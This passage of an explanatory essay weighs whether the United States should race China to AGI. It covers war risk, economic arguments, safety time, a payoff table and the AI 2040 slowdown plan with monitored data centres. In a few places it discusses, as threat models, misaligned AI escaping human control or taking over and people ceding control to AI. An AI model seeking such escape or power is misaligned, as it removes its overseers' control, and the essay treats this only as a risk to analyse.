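A clear lead could prevent a war if the rival became convinced it would lose. Rendall and colleagues also mention that AGI itself might help keep the peace by monitoring arms-control agreements, giving leaders better information in a crisis, and perhaps letting governments make promises they couldn't break.

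However, a lead in AI is hard to see because planners can't count AI capability the way they count missiles and aircraft. Two governments could therefore both enter a war expecting to win. One might also have suffered a cyberattack that it hadn't yet discovered. If leaders suspect that AI can find their submarines, they may treat an ambiguous warning as a real attack. Rendall and colleagues note that this fear could make states quick to fire even if it were unjustified.

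Trying to gain a lead can also be dangerous. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session of the game Intelligence Rising in Paris, with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. An hour in, the American team had blocked all chip exports to China, presumably to make their country safer, and the moderator warned that this had made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more likely. Both teams believed that reaching AGI first would bring them enormous power.

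Rendall and colleagues see reasons to doubt that China or the United States would start a preventive war. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. These reasons are only partly reassuring, because leaders who don't believe in superintelligence also won't prepare for losing control of it.

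A stable balance between rival powers may matter more than which one is ahead. Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) argue in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* that people can enjoy the benefits of AI only if rival powers keep enough stability between them to build institutions in which people retain real influence.

### Economic gain

The economic argument is the easiest to accept. If AGI could cure diseases and make people much richer, getting it earlier would be better, other things being equal. A country that hosts the leading companies would also collect more of the profits and taxes.

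But a country can gain from AI without being first, and while others gain too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that nobody talks about a "GDP race", because economic growth has no finish line. Commercial leadership is therefore a reason to invest in AI, and perhaps to protect some of it from theft, but not to give up safety to reach AGI a few months earlier.

Delay still does harm, since some people will die of diseases that earlier AI might have cured. How much harm it does depends on what the slower path looks like. Rodriguez and Cox summarise Kokotajlo's view that even AI frozen at its mid-2026 level would, over 20 years, transform the world about as much as the internet did. If that is right, a country could slow AI development considerably and still grow quickly.

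### Time to make AI safe

Aschenbrenner's best argument for a national lead is that a country well ahead could give up part of its lead to spend time on safety. In a close race, neither side can stop to fix a dangerous system without risking falling behind. This argument would appeal even to someone with no interest in dominating China.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe two further reasons supporters give for moving fast. The first is that safety researchers need advanced models to study, because what they learn from weak models may not apply to strong ones. The second is that advanced AI could do some of the safety research itself, in which case slowing AI down would also slow safety research.

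Critics argue that researchers can learn less from each model when development is faster. If AI develops twice as fast, each generation is at the frontier for half as long before a more dangerous one replaces it. Much safety work also consists of testing models for danger, which is of little use if nobody is willing to stop when a model fails. A country organised to win may find stopping particularly hard.

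The behaviour of the current leader, the United States, supports this objection. Aschenbrenner thought a lead would give the country room to slow down, but President Trump uses it as a reason not to. He has argued that winning would itself help to deal with AI's risks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). When technology executives called for a slower pace in September, he replied that they wanted to "stop our progress, because we're leading China by a lot".

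The companies might slow down anyway. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk supported Dario Amodei's call for a more controlled pace. According to the Greek news site Reporter, David Sacks, who designed the administration's hands-off approach to AI, told the companies to slow down if they wanted to and stop pretending they needed anyone's permission. But a company that slows down alone may lose its place to another American company within weeks. Partly for this reason, Amodei and other executives want an exemption from competition law so they can coordinate on safety. The country can use its lead over China for safety work only if its leading companies agree to slow down together.

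The lead may also be too short to make a superintelligence safe. Kokotajlo thinks that aligning one will probably take more than a year, and the American lead has averaged seven months since 2023. If he is right, the United States could spend its whole lead on safety and still not finish, although the extra months would be very useful if alignment turned out to be easier than he expects.

### Whether racing pays for the country that races

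Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum try to show that racing is a bad idea even for a selfish country. They start with the payoffs that supporters of racing assume. They then lower the value of a race between two countries, because it is so dangerous, and the value of racing alone, because the winner may not get a decisive advantage.

| What happens | Supporters' view | After adding the dangers | After doubting the prize |
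|---|---|---|---|
| Neither country races | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| This country races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Their conclusion that racing is no longer the dominant strategy is true only in a narrow sense. In the last column, a country gets 3 whether or not it races, as long as its rival holds back. If the rival races, the country gets 1 by racing too and 0 by holding back. Racing is never worse and sometimes better, so a country with any doubt that its rival will hold back should still race. This result depends only on the order of the payoffs, which they ask readers to focus on instead of the exact numbers.

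Their argument therefore depends on how much cooperation adds to the value of mutual restraint. If it raised that value from 3 to 4, a country would do better to hold back whenever it thought its rival was more likely than not to do the same. They also argue that holding back makes the rival less likely to race. They leave open whether a mutual race might be worse than losing, in which case a country should hold back even against a rival certain to race.

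#### The dangers that a winner would still face

The feared dangers include misaligned AI taking over, people misusing AI that works as intended, and preventive war. Rapid change could also cause repeated disruptions until society collapsed, or competition could lead people to hand AI more and more power until they no longer controlled anything important. If each of these five dangers had an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe (a figure invented for illustration), the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 23%. Solving alignment completely would remove only the risk of a misaligned AI takeover, leaving about 19%. Aligned AI might help reduce the other four risks, but reducing them also depends on laws and agreements, which take time to negotiate.

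Losing control of the AI differs from the other ways a race could go wrong because no country wins. Rendall and colleagues write that a state with superintelligence could become the world's first single ruler, but that the AI could take that place instead.

How likely an AI is to escape human control is uncertain, and experts disagree. Rendall and colleagues don't call it inevitable, and they suggest less demanding precautions than winning a race. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. It could share alignment methods with China for the same reason, since an escaped Chinese AI would be no less dangerous to American cities than an escaped American one.

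### Power at home and among allies

An AGI lead could strengthen a country but leave its citizens with less power. Kokotajlo points out that a president can't easily use nuclear weapons to become a dictator, because they are useless in most domestic politics. Superintelligence would be useful for winning elections, watching opponents and running a government without its usual staff. Americans who want to be safe from a foreign dictator therefore have reason to ask who would control their own country's AI. According to a New York Times headline that Rendall and colleagues cite, Trump thinks a smart president is all it takes to rein in AI, but relying on that would leave the country with little protection against a bad president.

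A supporter of a national lead could reply that American courts, elections and a free press would restrain whoever controlled the AI, as they have restrained powerful people before. But those institutions work slowly, and they rely on officials and soldiers who can refuse an illegal order. A government that had replaced many of these people with obedient AI would be harder to stop.

Allies have a similar problem, with less say over the outcome. The AI Action Plan counts them among the winners, and a Japanese or German government might well prefer American leadership to Chinese, but it might still not welcome an American monopoly. The June 2026 order against Anthropic's models covered allied citizens too. An ally that depends on the United States alone has to hope that the next president will also be friendly. It would be safer with several suppliers or a capable system of its own, but either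 would weaken the American lead.

### AI 2040 and the case for letting others catch up

The *AI 2027* team has concluded that nobody should win the race to AGI. In July 2026 it published a second scenario, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, describing what it thinks governments should do. In that scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, just before AI would have taken over AI research, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of the early 2030s. In the meantime, dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders.

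The plan has four principles, which Kokotajlo explains in the interview with Rodriguez:

- Governments ban intelligence explosions, so AI improves at a more ordinary pace.
- Companies publish their research, including how they train their models and what values they put into them. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), they would keep only the model weights secret.
- Other companies and countries reach the frontier. This should follow from the first two principles, since the leaders would be moving slowly and publishing their methods.
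- Each side can destroy the data centres built after the deal if it breaks down.

Each country would regulate its own companies, and the others would check that it did. Kokotajlo's team estimates that about 99% of the computing power suitable for AI is in large data centres that governments could declare. Monitoring equipment would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre. A secret project using smuggled chips would have too little computing power to keep up with the public ones.

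The team argues for giving up a lead because it expects the winner to be only slightly ahead and unwilling to slow down, and it doesn't expect people to keep control of the AI. If they did, the team thinks a tiny group, or even one person, would command the world's only superintelligences for some months. People who think either loss of control or this concentration of power is unlikely will find the plan much less attractive.

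Even on the scenario's slower path, the economy roughly doubles every year, and by 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have jobs, while a "citizens' dividend" replaces lost wages. Such fast growth without a race weakens the economic case for racing, though this argument relies on the team's own growth model. The team gives the plan, or something like it, only a 5–20% chance of happening, and Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even if it does.

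#### Objections to the plan

A deal that breaks down could be worse than no deal. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* warns that computing power would pile up during the slowdown, so any later race would be much faster. Kokotajlo agrees that computing power could grow 10 or even 100 times, which is why he wants both sides to be able to destroy the new data centres. How much this matters depends on how dangerous the present course is. If extinction is already 99% likely, a faster race can't raise the risk much. If it is 10% likely, and a shortage of chips would have prevented an intelligence explosion, the plan could create the danger it was meant to avoid.

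Another objection, from *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, is that the plan explains in detail how each side could see and destroy the other's computing power, but not how the two governments would agree on what to allow. If the only penalty for a small violation is to destroy data centres on both sides, a country may get away with many small violations.

American politics is another obstacle. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's launch post asked why the US government wouldn't just take over the AI companies, which would be simpler and probably popular. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, America makes only good choices in the scenario, while other countries behave as they normally would and sometimes try to thwart it. The scenario is therefore useful for testing whether a wise American policy could survive foreign opposition, but it can't show that an American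 government would choose that policy.

Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. Much of China's progress comes from following American work, so slowing that work would slow China too. If the United States stopped completely with a six-month lead, the two governments would have about a year, according to Gan's model, to reach an agreement before China caught up.

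### Political support for a slower pace

Kokotajlo told Axios that it is worth recommending a good plan even if the audience probably won't listen. Some of that audience has begun to listen. By September 2026, Reporter says, members of Trump's party and some of his allies in the technology industry worried that Trump took the risks too lightly. In November, Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, VOA reports.

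About 1,337 AI company employees, including senior staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, asked the US government to help pace AI progress, according to Clark, an Anthropic co-founder. Tens of thousands of people signed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until it has broad scientific and public support. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers cited by Rendall and colleagues, 40% saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043.

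These show concern about AI, but they don't measure how people feel about national dominance. Petition signers choose to take part, so they don't represent the public or even their own profession. Someone who fears superintelligence might also want the United States to build it first, as Aschenbrenner did.

A poll that asked Americans only whether their country should "win the AI race" would have the same problem as Trump's slogan, because people could say yes while meaning very different things. A better poll would ask separately about having the best AI companies, keeping military AI ahead of China's, and using AI to force other countries to change their policies. It would also put matching questions to people in China and US-allied countries. The allied answers would be especially useful to Washington because its chip controls depend on those countries.
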